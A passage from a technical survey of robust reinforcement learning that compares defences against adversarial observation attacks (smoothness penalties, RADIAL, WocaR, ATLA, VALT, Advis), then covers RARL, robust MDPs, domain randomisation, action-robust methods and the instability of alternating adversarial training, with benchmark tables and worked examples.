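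On the Atari game RoadRunner, an agent trained on the average error scored 43,795 without an attack and 0 under a ten-step PGD attack. An agent trained on the largest errors scored 49,500 and 48,230 respectively. However, these tests used attacks that target one action at a time, not learned attackers that plan ahead.

### Penalising policies that react to small shifts

The most widely used defence adds a penalty, or regulariser, to the training loss when small changes in the observation change the agent's action. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a bound on how much return an attack can cost:

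$$\max_s \left[V^{\pi}(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\left(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\right), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

Here $\tilde{V}$ is the value under the worst attack, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. The bound justifies the penalty, but it is very loose and guarantees little about a real agent. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, while the return can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if no allowed perturbation shifts the action probabilities by more than about 0.005.

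A PPO agent for continuous control draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Its penalty is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \left(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \left(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\right)$$

The sum covers the states the agent visited. A DQN agent is instead penalised when, on an altered frame, another action's Q-value exceeds or comes close to that of the action it preferred on the original frame.

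Plain gradient ascent cannot find the worst $\hat{s}$ if it starts at $\hat{s} = s$, where the PPO penalty has a gradient of zero, so Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the search. They also tried convex relaxation, which computes limits on the network's output over all allowed inputs. The simplest version passes intervals through the network. If a neuron computes $2x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives limits on the final action. These limits are wider than necessary, but no allowed input can produce an action outside them.

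On Humanoid, a hard task to learn with 376 numbers per observation, the strongest of five attacks cut an ordinary PPO agent's reward from 5,271 to 884. An agent trained with the penalty earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest one, so the penalty improved the reward even when there was no attack.

The penalty treats every change of action alike, although some changes are harmless. RADIAL, introduced by Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, takes the difference in value into account. For DQN, it computes an interval for each action's Q-value under all allowed perturbations. Where the interval of another action $y$ overlaps that of the chosen action $a$, the loss grows by

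$$\left[Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\right] \cdot \max\left(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \eta\right)$$

with $\overline{Q}$ and $\underline{Q}$ the upper and lower limits and $\eta$ a safety margin of half the difference in Q-values. Suppose the chosen action is worth 10 and its lower limit is 8. An alternative worth 9.8 with an upper limit of 11.8 adds $0.2 \times 3.9 = 0.78$ to the loss. An alternative worth 4 with an upper limit of 9 adds $6 \times 4 = 24$, so training works mainly on preventing the costly mistake.

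For PPO, RADIAL replaces the probability of each action in the training data with a pessimistic one. Actions that turned out better than expected get the lowest probability an attack could give them, and actions that turned out worse get the highest. Minimising the resulting loss makes good actions likely even under attack.

### Planning for the worst without an attacker

A policy can react very little to false observations and still be fragile. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. In fog the wide bridge may be the better choice, because even a slight sideways step on the narrow one can be fatal. A smoothness penalty on its own gives the agent no reason to avoid the narrow bridge.

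WocaR, introduced by Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, learns a second Q-function that estimates the return under the worst attack. Let $\mathcal{A}_{adv}(s)$ be the set of actions that an attacker can induce in state $s$. The worst-case Q-function $\underline{Q}$ satisfies

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{adv}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\right]$$

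Suppose an agent earns 10 for crossing a narrow bridge and 8 for crossing a wide one, and a false reading can make it step sideways once on either. The ordinary Q-function assigns the narrow bridge a higher value. In the worst case, however, the agent falls off the narrow bridge and earns 0, while it still earns about 8 on the wide one.

WocaR uses bounds on the network's outputs to find the actions an attack could induce. These bounds may include some actions that no attack can cause, so the estimate of worst-case value can be too pessimistic but, apart from learning errors, is never too optimistic. WocaR trains the worst-case Q-function on experience the agent already collects. It then trains the agent to prefer actions that do well both normally and in the worst case, and applies the smoothness penalty more heavily in states where a wrong action would lose more reward.

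### Training against a learned attacker

Another family of defences trains a real attacker alongside the agent. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues separated two sources of weakness. A neural network may misread its input, but a policy can also be fragile in itself, like the one in their grid world. Smoothing the network addresses only the misreading. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), is meant to improve the policy itself:

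1. Hold the agent fixed and train an SA-RL adversary against it.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent on the observations that the adversary produces.
3. Repeat until training ends.

When the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable problem, since several true states can produce the same observation. Earlier observations and actions help the agent tell these states apart. In the grid world, a policy that used this history avoided the traps under the same attack that had defeated the memoryless policy. ATLA therefore has a version with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. Zhang and colleagues found this version more robust than one without memory.

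PA-ATLA keeps the alternating training but uses the PA-AD attacker, whose learned part only has to choose an action. On Ant, that part outputs 8 numbers per step instead of 111.

The agent may still learn to resist only the attacker it trained with. Liang and colleagues noticed that a PA-ATLA agent had learned to hop on one leg in the Walker task, while their own WocaR agent lowered its body. They suspected that the PA-ATLA agent had overfitted to its attacker.

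### Getting the attacker from data the agent already has

ATLA roughly doubles the number of steps the agent needs in its environment. It also suits only on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn from fresh experience and then discard it. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC need far fewer steps because they reuse stored experience, but that experience comes from earlier versions of the agent, and ATLA's adversary has to learn against the current one.

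Nakanishi and colleagues avoid training a separate adversary by reinforcement learning. For a fixed agent, the adversary's value is the agent's value with the sign reversed, so the agent's own Q-function already shows which false observations would hurt. Their method, virtual alternative training (VALT), draws false observations $\tilde{s}$ with probability

$$\nu(\tilde{s}|s) \propto p(\tilde{s}|s)\, \exp\left(-V(s,\tilde{s})/\alpha\right)$$

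where $p$ is uniform over the allowed observations, $V(s,\tilde{s})$ is the agent's value in state $s$ when it acts on $\tilde{s}$, and $\alpha$ here sets how harsh the attack is. If two observations lead to values of 10 and 8, $\alpha = 1$ selects the more harmful one 88% of the time and $\alpha = 10$ selects it 55% of the time. The VALT-SOFT variant trains a network to produce this distribution. VALT-EPS mixes random perturbations with the worst one that a gradient search finds.

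The table shows Nakanishi and colleagues' results on two MuJoCo tasks. Rewards are averages over 20 episodes for the median training run. "Worst" is the lowest average reward under any attack they tried, and steps are in millions.

| Method | HalfCheetah: steps | Clean | Worst | Walker2d: steps | Clean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5 | 5917 | −128 | 5 | 3895 | 540 |
| PPO with smoothness penalty | 5 | 5613 | 2839 | 5 | 4323 | 281 |
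| ATLA | 10 | 5082 | 3504 | 10 | 3948 | 2359 |
| PA-ATLA | 10 | 5137 | 3235 | 10 | 3370 | 1625 |
| WocaR | 2 | 4388 | 1566 | 2 | 4579 | 3791 |
| SAC | 1 | 10985 | −51 | 1.5 | 5866 | 337 |
| SAC with smoothness penalty | 1 | 6350 | 2026 | 1.5 | 5840 | 5180 |
| VALT-EPS | 1 | 6027 | 4647 | 1.5 | 5901 | 3442 |
| VALT-SOFT | 1 | 5881 | 3584 | 1.5 | 5604 | 4981 |

On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS has a higher worst-test score than any other method and uses a tenth as many steps as ATLA. But on Walker2d, SAC with the simple smoothness penalty beats both versions of VALT. On Ant, PPO with the penalty scored 3,196 in its worst test after 10 million steps, compared with 2,757 for VALT-SOFT after 3 million.

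Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, estimate the return under attack from episodes that the agent played without one. Their method, Advis, computes RADIAL's pessimistic action probabilities, $\pi^{wc}$, and reweights each recorded episode by

$$\rho = \prod_{k} \frac{\pi^{wc}(a_k|s_k)}{\pi(a_k|s_k)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data. Take two one-step episodes with returns of 10 and 2, whose actions each had a probability of 0.5. If an attack would change these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, and the estimated return under attack is $(0.4 \times 10 + 1.6 \times 2)/2 = 3.6$ instead of 6. Training then raises this estimate or shrinks its gap from the clean return. Unlike WocaR, Advis needs no second Q-function, and unlike ATLA it needs no extra episodes.

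Long episodes make the weights unstable. If the ratio is 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the product is less than 0.00003, so the episode adds almost nothing to the average. Advis therefore works on short stretches of each episode, raises the perturbation budget gradually and can normalise the weights. The estimate is still approximate, partly because there may be no single attack that produces all the pessimistic probabilities together.

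### Why the worst score counts

In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests on Walker2d, the PPO agent with the smoothness penalty looked almost invulnerable under six of eight attacks.

| Attack | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 4323 |
| Random noise | 4320 |
| Largest change of action | 4305 |
| PGD | 4162 |
| Robust Sarsa | 4097 |
| SA-RL, trained with PPO | 4101 |
| PA-AD, trained with PPO | 3967 |
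| SA-RL, trained with SAC | 293 |
| PA-AD, trained with SAC | 281 |

An attacker can choose the most effective of the eight attacks, under which the agent earns only 281. The average over all eight, about 3,190, therefore makes the agent look more robust than it is. The agent had survived the same attack methods that brought it down when the attacker was trained with a different algorithm.

Andam and colleagues trained 432 PA-AD attackers with different settings against each of six defences and found little overlap between the settings that worked best against each defence. An attacker tuned on one agent can therefore make a different agent look safer than it is. For their main comparison, they tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200. All the agents were trained for 2 million steps.

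| Method | HalfCheetah: clean | Worst | Walker2d: clean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4903 | 3796 | 6129 | 401 |
| RADIAL | 4054 | 4028 | 3114 | 543 |
| ATLA | 5401 | 343 | 6132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4294 | 1934 | 5781 | 1624 |
| WocaR | 5666 | −89 | 6403 | 185 |
| Advis | 4781 | 4111 | 4627 | 2155 |

Advis has the highest worst score on both tasks, though its lead over RADIAL on HalfCheetah is small. On Walker2d, the smoothness penalty scored higher than Advis when Andam and colleagues averaged over more than the worst 2% of attackers.

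WocaR's worst score on Walker2d is 185 in Andam and colleagues' tests and 3,791 in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, with the same perturbation limit and number of training steps. Andam and colleagues used more attackers, and adding attackers can lower a worst score but not raise it. They also reimplemented all the methods and tested each without the extra smoothness penalty that earlier papers had often added. They report that existing code for WocaR omits the weighting by state importance that its paper describes. The published results don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap, so worst scores from different papers are not comparable.

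### What robustness costs

The loss of clean performance varies widely between tasks. On HalfCheetah, SAC's score drops by more than 40%, from 10,985 to about 6,000, with any of the three defences that Nakanishi and colleagues ran for the same number of steps. On Walker2d, the same defences lower the score by at most 5%. With interval bounds, CAR-DQN did at least as well as ordinary DQN in three of the four Atari games and only slightly worse on Freeway (33.3 against 33.9), which roughly fits Li and colleagues' theory. But their Atari perturbations were very small, while the limit on HalfCheetah is 0.15 on each normalised reading, enough to obscure the runner's real posture.

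Training time also depends on the task. On Atari, Li and colleagues needed about 27 hours to train a DQN agent with the smoothness penalty, 20 with WocaR, 14 with CAR-DQN and 12 with RADIAL, all on the same hardware. RADIAL was no longer the fastest on HalfCheetah, where Andam and colleagues found that training took about 1.4 times as long as plain PPO for Advis at a similar batch size, 1.9 times for the smoothness penalty, 2.0 for RADIAL, 2.1 for ATLA and WocaR, and 3.9 for PA-ATLA. Running the learned attackers against these six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per task.

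## Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

The attacks described so far gave the agent false readings, but the environment itself can also differ from the one the agent trained in. Most robot policies learn in a simulator, because training on real machines is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, and no simulator gets every mass and friction coefficient right. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) proposed treating every such mismatch as an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect on a walking robot is much like a push against its feet. An agent that can cope with any push of limited strength should therefore cope with a simulator that is somewhat wrong. Their method, usually called RARL, trains a second learner, the adversary, to find the pushes that most hinder the agent.

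### The origin in control theory

Control engineers had used the same idea for decades under the name of H-infinity control. Let $w_t$ be the disturbance at time $t$ and $z_t$ the resulting error, such as a pendulum's deviation from upright. The H-infinity norm of a controlled system is the largest ratio of error to disturbance that any disturbance can produce. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, write its square as

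$$\|T\|_\infty^2 = \sup_{w \neq 0} \frac{\sum_t \|z_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|w_t\|^2}$$

A modelling error works like a feedback loop, in which a deviation makes the model's prediction wrong and the wrong prediction acts as a new disturbance. Suppose the system's norm is 2, so a disturbance causes a deviation at most twice its size. If the modelling error turns a deviation of size 1 into a disturbance of size 0.4, the next deviation is at most 0.8, the one after that at most 0.64, and the total stays below 5. If it produces a disturbance of 0.6, each round can multiply the deviation by 1.2, and the deviation may grow without limit. By the small gain theorem, a system with norm at most $g$ stays stable under any stable modelling error whose gain is below $1/g$. The designer can apply this rule without knowing what causes the error, provided they know how large it can be.

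Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper of 2000 with a journal version in 2005, turned this into a learning problem. They started from a known equivalence between the H-infinity bound and a game in which a controller $u$ plays against a disturber $w$. In discrete time the game is

$$\min_u \max_w \sum_t \left(\|z_t\|^2 - g^2 \|w_t\|^2\right)$$

If the controller can keep this sum at or below zero against every disturbance, the norm is at most $g$. The term $g^2\|w_t\|^2$ penalizes disturbance, so the disturber gains only from disturbances that cause more error than the penalty offsets.

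Morimoto and Doya trained an actor, a disturber and a value function together on a simulated pendulum that weighed 1 kg and had a friction coefficient of 0.01. An ordinary controller needed fewer swings than the robust one to get this pendulum upright. When they raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, only the robust controller still got it upright.

### The game and the training procedure

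RARL scales this up with neural networks and replaces the penalty on disturbance with a cap on its strength. The agent and the adversary play a two-player zero-sum Markov game. At each step, both observe the state $s_t$, then the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and the adversary simultaneously chooses a force $f_t$. The next state depends on both choices, and the agent receives the reward while the adversary receives its negative. Training aims for the max-min objective given earlier, $\max_{\pi} \min_{\xi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\xi}[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, f_t)]$, where the reward can now also depend on the force.

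The adversary need not have the same abilities as the agent. A walking robot moves its joints, but the adversary can push directly on the robot's feet, and in a simulator the adversary could even change the friction mid-stride. Unlike an opponent in a competitive game, the adversary is used only during training.

A solution to the game is an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. Computing one exactly takes time exponential in the number of actions, so Pinto and colleagues approximate it by updating the agent against a fixed adversary, then the adversary against the fixed agent, and repeating. The adversary has to keep learning, because an agent that always faces the same pushes could overfit to them. ATLA later used the same alternation for false observations. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency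 Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RARL as a dominant approach to robust reinforcement learning, although its training is often unstable and can produce overcautious agents.

### Training for the worst fraction of outcomes

An agent with a high average return may still fail badly under some conditions. Take ten equally likely levels of friction. Policy A earns 100 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth, while policy B earns 80 on all ten. A has the better average, 90 against 80. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead averages over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

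$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho \mid \rho \le q_\alpha\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the policy's expected return under one set of conditions, and $q_\alpha$ is the value such that a fraction $\alpha$ of these returns are at or below it. With $\alpha = 0.2$, policy A scores 50 (the average of 0 and 100) and policy B scores 80.

EPOpt optimises this quantity directly. It samples simulators with different masses and frictions and trains on the ones where the agent does worst. The designer must decide in advance which parameters might be wrong, but Pinto and colleagues considered it infeasible to list them all, so they used the adversary to steer episodes towards bad outcomes instead. The cap on the adversary's force takes the place of $\alpha$. A cap of zero gives ordinary training, and a higher cap makes the agent train on worse outcomes. If the cap is too high, the adversary can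 always prevent success.

The correspondence is loose because Pinto and colleagues give no formula for converting a force into a percentage, and because a perfect adversary would produce the worst outcome it could rather than an average over bad outcomes.

### What the experiments found

Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with plain TRPO on five MuJoCo tasks. They trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds. The table gives the average return of the best policy from each method, tested without disturbance.

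| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" claims in its abstract to show conclusively that RARL outperforms the baseline even without an adversary. When the best policies are compared, this is true of only two of the five tasks. RARL gained 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d, tied on InvertedPendulum, and lost about 1% on Swimmer and Hopper. The averages over all 50 policies support the claim better, since RARL's was higher on all four tasks plotted. The plots omit InvertedPendulum, where the two methods did about equally well. Ordinary training often fails on such tasks, and on Walker2d only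 a small fraction of runs learn to walk stably, so much of RARL's benefit without disturbance seems to come from having fewer bad runs.

Pinto and colleagues next trained a new adversary against each finished policy. The RARL policies were more robust than the baseline, which is unsurprising because they had trained against the same kind of force. The tests with changed physics are more informative, because the adversary had never altered mass or friction. When the mass of the pendulum or the robot's torso varied, RARL policies kept more of their return than the baseline. Changing the friction from its training value also reduced the baseline's return sharply, and RARL's by less. On Hopper and HalfCheetah they varied mass and friction together, and RARL did better for most combinations. This is good evidence that training against adversarial forces also makes policies more robust to errors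 in the physics, at least in simulation. They did not test a real robot or compare RARL with training on varied masses and frictions.

The adversary's pushes also made physical sense. When the pole was vertical and the cart beneath it was moving fast, the adversary pushed in the direction of motion, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole upright. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have recovered by slowing down.

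### The worst case over a set of models

The theory of robust MDPs addresses the same problem without a learned opponent. A robust MDP replaces the single transition function $T$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

$$\max_\pi \min_{T \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

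*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the model to two papers of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. For an arbitrary set $\mathcal{P}$, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for a fixed policy, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026). It becomes tractable if the worst case may choose the transition probabilities for each state and action independently, a property called (s,a)-rectangularity. The value then obeys a robust Bellman equation, which repeated application solves:

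$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Rectangularity can make the agent far too pessimistic. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) illustrates this with a small MDP. From a start state, the first action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad one otherwise, and the second action has these probabilities swapped. Only the good state gives a reward, and both states lead back to the start. If one unknown $p$ governs both actions, an agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the worst case can send both actions to the bad state, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

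*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) raises the same objection for applications in which many transitions depend on common factors. A robot's unknown mass is one such factor. A rectangular model allows the robot to be heavy when it climbs and light when it brakes, although a real robot's mass is the same in both cases.

RARL can be treated as a robust MDP. Once the adversary's policy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with transition probabilities $\mathbb{E}_{f \sim \xi(s)}[T(s'|s,a,f)]$, so $\mathcal{P}$ contains every transition function that the permitted forces can produce. The adversary chooses its force without seeing the agent's action, so the force can depend on the state but not on the action. This is a milder assumption called s-rectangularity, which Grand-Clément connects with simultaneous-move games. RARL still prepares the agent for forces that vary between states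 in ways that no fixed error in mass would produce. However, it lacks the guarantee of robust MDP algorithms, which can compute the worst case for a finite set of states, because a neural adversary only approximates that worst case.

### Sampling models at random

Roboticists more often use domain randomisation, which needs no adversary. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws its parameters at random, and the agent learns to maximise its average return over the draws. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes randomising what the agent sees, such as lighting and textures, from randomising the dynamics, such as masses, joint friction and contact forces. In the earlier example with ten levels of friction, policy A would score higher under this method, since failing on one level in ten barely lowers its average.

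Domain randomisation has a strong record on real robots. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) describes a quadrotor that flew using a policy trained in randomised simulations, and a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube after training with randomisation ranges that widened as the policy improved. Randomisation was not enough on its own for a four-legged robot, and the engineers first had to improve their model of the motors and then randomise what remained uncertain. Lee and Lee point out that the results depend on the chosen ranges. A range that is too narrow may exclude real-world conditions, while RARL's adversary can produce effects that nobody thought to randomise.

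Theory covers few of the cases in which an agent trained in simulation is used on a real robot. The known bounds on how much performance the agent loses require a finite set of actions, according to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), but most robots choose from a continuous range.

### Adversaries that act through the agent's own actions

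Both robust MDPs and domain randomisation require the designer to describe what may vary. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, reduced that description to one number, $\alpha$, by letting the adversary interfere only with the agent's actions. They defined two versions:

- In the probabilistic version, the adversary takes over completely with probability $\alpha$ at each step. This resembles a sudden shove.
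- In the noisy version, the world always receives the blend $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$ of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $b$. This resembles a constant force, such as extra weight.

The probabilistic version is a robust MDP with a rectangular set. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give its Bellman equation, here with $\alpha$ for the probability of interference:

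$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_b Q(s,b)$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$. On a path beside a cliff, the best action is worth 10 and the worst −50, so the state is worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$. On a path further inland, the best action is worth 8 and the worst 6, so the state is worth 7.8 and the agent learns to walk inland. Liu, Liu and colleagues also proved that, with finitely many states and actions, learning the robust policy takes as many episodes as learning an ordinary optimal policy, up to logarithmic factors.

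In the noisy version, the agent's best policy may be random. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, the reward is the distance of the blended action from 0, and $\alpha = 0.5$. Against any fixed action $a$, the adversary plays $-a$ and the reward is 0. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between −1 and 1 earns 0.5 on average, whatever the adversary does. Tessler and colleagues nevertheless trained deterministic policies for both versions and called their approach to the noisy one a heuristic.

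The probabilistic and noisy versions both beat an ordinary agent on most of the MuJoCo tasks tested, with and without disturbances. The probabilistic version did worse than the ordinary agent on InvertedPendulum, perhaps because a strong adversary makes that task impossible. The noisy version was sensitive to training settings.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, dispense with the trained adversary. Much as WocaR does for observations, they learn a second Q-function that assumes the worst allowed shift $\delta$ at every future step:

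$$Q_{adv}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\, Q_{adv}(s', a'+\delta)\right]$$

PGD finds the worst shift, and the agent trains on a weighted mix of its ordinary and worst-case values. They proved that the exact form of this procedure converges to the optimal robust policy. The table shows their results with TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous control. "Attacked" is the return under the strongest attack they tried. The row for Tessler and colleagues gives the better of the two versions for each score.

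| Method | Ant: clean | Attacked | Walker2d: clean | Attacked | HalfCheetah: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 5548 | 719 | 3953 | 740 | 9745 | 2941 |
| TD3 with random action noise | 5330 | 2130 | 3830 | 1064 | 11167 | 2902 |
| Tessler and colleagues | 705 | 56 | 2616 | 1070 | 1461 | 676 |
| Nie and colleagues | 6228 | 2853 | 4725 | 1172 | 12088 | 3228 |

The new method has the highest score in every column, but its lead under attack on Walker2d and HalfCheetah is smaller than the standard errors. Training with random noise did nearly as well on those two tasks, although it hardly helped the image classifiers of Goodfellow and colleagues. The main tests also did not include an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the kind that exposed weak defences against false observations. The older method's collapse on Ant and HalfCheetah contrasts with what Tessler and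 colleagues reported, and its sensitivity to settings may explain part of the difference.

Lee and Lee note that letting the adversary alter only the agent's actions bounds its influence, but works better for errors in those actions than for lasting changes in the dynamics. For example, an adversary that can only move a robot's joints cannot make the floor slippery.

### Adversaries that rearrange the environment

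An adversary can also change the state directly, for example by moving the cars around a self-driving agent. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this during training without a learned adversary. They take the gradient of the agent's value function $V$ and step in the direction that lowers the value fastest:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \frac{\nabla_x V(x)}{\|\nabla_x V(x)\|}$$

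The simulator then moves the other cars and changes their speeds so that the real situation matches $x'$. In a highway simulation with traffic twice as dense as in their training, agents trained this way in light traffic drove at least as well as agents trained in the dense traffic. Showing the agent $x'$ as a false observation while leaving the cars in place brought no improvement. With these false observations, the agent saw dangers that did not exist and learned to treat dangerous-looking scenes as safe.

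The method also beat RARL by a wide margin, but the comparison did not fully test RARL because it left out the alternating training that Pinto and colleagues considered necessary. The adversary trained for a million steps, and then the agent trained against it for another million. At large disturbance sizes, the learned adversaries did more harm than the gradient method, probably because they could plan ahead.

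In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) allow the attacker to act only once, before the episode begins. They test the attack in the game Overcooked, where a single policy controls two cooks who make and serve soup. The attacker may place up to three items, such as an onion on an empty counter, and all the resulting kitchens could arise in normal play. The attack uses gradients to estimate how much each item would lower the probability of the agent's usual actions, then combines the most harmful items.

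An agent that earns almost no reward in the altered kitchen has little to learn from, so adversarial training can fail to start. Wang and Liu's defence, boosted adversarial training (BAT), first teaches the agent by imitation to act in altered kitchens roughly as it did in the original. It then trains the agent by reinforcement learning on a mixture of original and altered kitchens. The table gives average scores on two of the six kitchen layouts.

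| Training | Cross: unchanged | Random items | Attack | Coordination Ring: unchanged | Random items | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400 | 36 | 5 | 342 | 88 | 37 |
| RADIAL | 288 | 48 | 51 | 274 | 139 | 103 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 392 | 173 | 91 | 312 | 240 | 221 |
| BAT | 460 | 279 | 196 | 373 | 270 | 197 |

Randomly placed items cut the ordinary agent's score on the Cross layout by about 90%, so it could fail in a slightly untidy kitchen even without an attacker. RADIAL defends against small shifts in every input value, but it helps little against a misplaced item, such as an onion. Training from varied starting kitchens uses the same altered kitchens as BAT but skips the imitation stage. Under attack, it beats BAT on two of the six layouts and nearly matches it on a third, which suggests that much of BAT's protection comes from the variety of kitchens.

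## Why adversarial training becomes unstable or over-cautious, and the proposed repairs

In RARL, the agent and the adversary each learn against an opponent that keeps changing. Their updates can make the system unstable, or the agent can learn to beat only the adversary it trained against. If the adversary is too strong, the agent may learn nothing or learn to avoid the task.

### Instability in a very simple system

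Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested RARL's alternating updates on linear systems with quadratic costs, a basic model in control theory. The updates destabilised the system even with exact gradients, in a setup where neither neural networks nor sampling noise could be the cause.

A one-dimensional case shows how this can happen. The next state is $x + u + w$, where the agent plays $u = -Kx$ and the adversary chooses $w$. The agent minimises, and the adversary maximises, the sum over time of

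$$x^2 + u^2 - 5w^2$$

The last term penalizes the adversary for pushing. With $K = 0.2$ and no adversary, the state shrinks by 20% per step and the total cost is about $2.89x^2$. But an adversary that plays $w = 0.2x$ cancels the agent's correction, so the state never shrinks. Each step then adds $1.04x^2 - 0.2x^2 = 0.84x^2$, and the total grows without limit. With $K = 0.6$, the adversary would have to play $w = 0.6x$ to hold the state in place, and its penalty of $1.8x^2$ per step would exceed its gain of $1.36x^2$.

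To find the worst cost for any $K$, write it as $Px^2$. It must satisfy

$$Px^2 = \max_w \left[(1+K^2)x^2 - 5w^2 + P\left((1-K)x + w\right)^2\right]$$

If $P$ is above 5, a larger push always pays and there is no maximum. If $P$ is below 5, the best push is $w = P(1-K)x/(5-P)$, and substituting it gives

$$P = 1 + K^2 + \frac{5P(1-K)^2}{5-P}$$

For $K = 0.6$ this becomes $P^2 - 5.56P + 6.8 = 0$. The smaller root is about 1.82, so the worst cost is about $1.82x^2$. For $K = 0.2$ it becomes $P^2 - 2.84P + 5.2 = 0$, which has no real solution, so the worst cost is infinite. Any $K$ between 0 and 2 stabilises the undisturbed system, but only values between 0.5 and about 1.28 also keep the worst cost finite against the adversary.

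Zhang, Hu and Başar call such values robustly stabilising. In their example, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 per time step without control. The starting controller reduced this factor to 0.63, so the state shrank, but it was not robustly stabilising. Training the adversary against it made the system unstable, even with tiny training steps.

Starting from a robustly stabilising controller did not always help. In a second run, the adversary converged to its best response, but training the agent against that fixed adversary then destabilised the system. This happened because the fixed adversary pushes in proportion to the state and is penalised for every push, so letting the state grow can lower the objective that the agent is minimising.

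The proposed remedy is a double loop:

1. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary until it reaches its best response.
2. Improve the agent by one small step, then return to the first stage.

The agent changes its controller only slightly before the adversary responds, so it can't exploit an outdated opponent. Zhang, Hu and Başar proved that if the first controller is robustly stabilising and the steps are small enough, every later controller is also robustly stabilising and the sequence converges to the equilibrium. In the one-dimensional case, the largest permitted step from $K = 0.6$ leads to about 0.74. $K$ then settles near 0.72, where the worst-case cost is $1.72x^2$.

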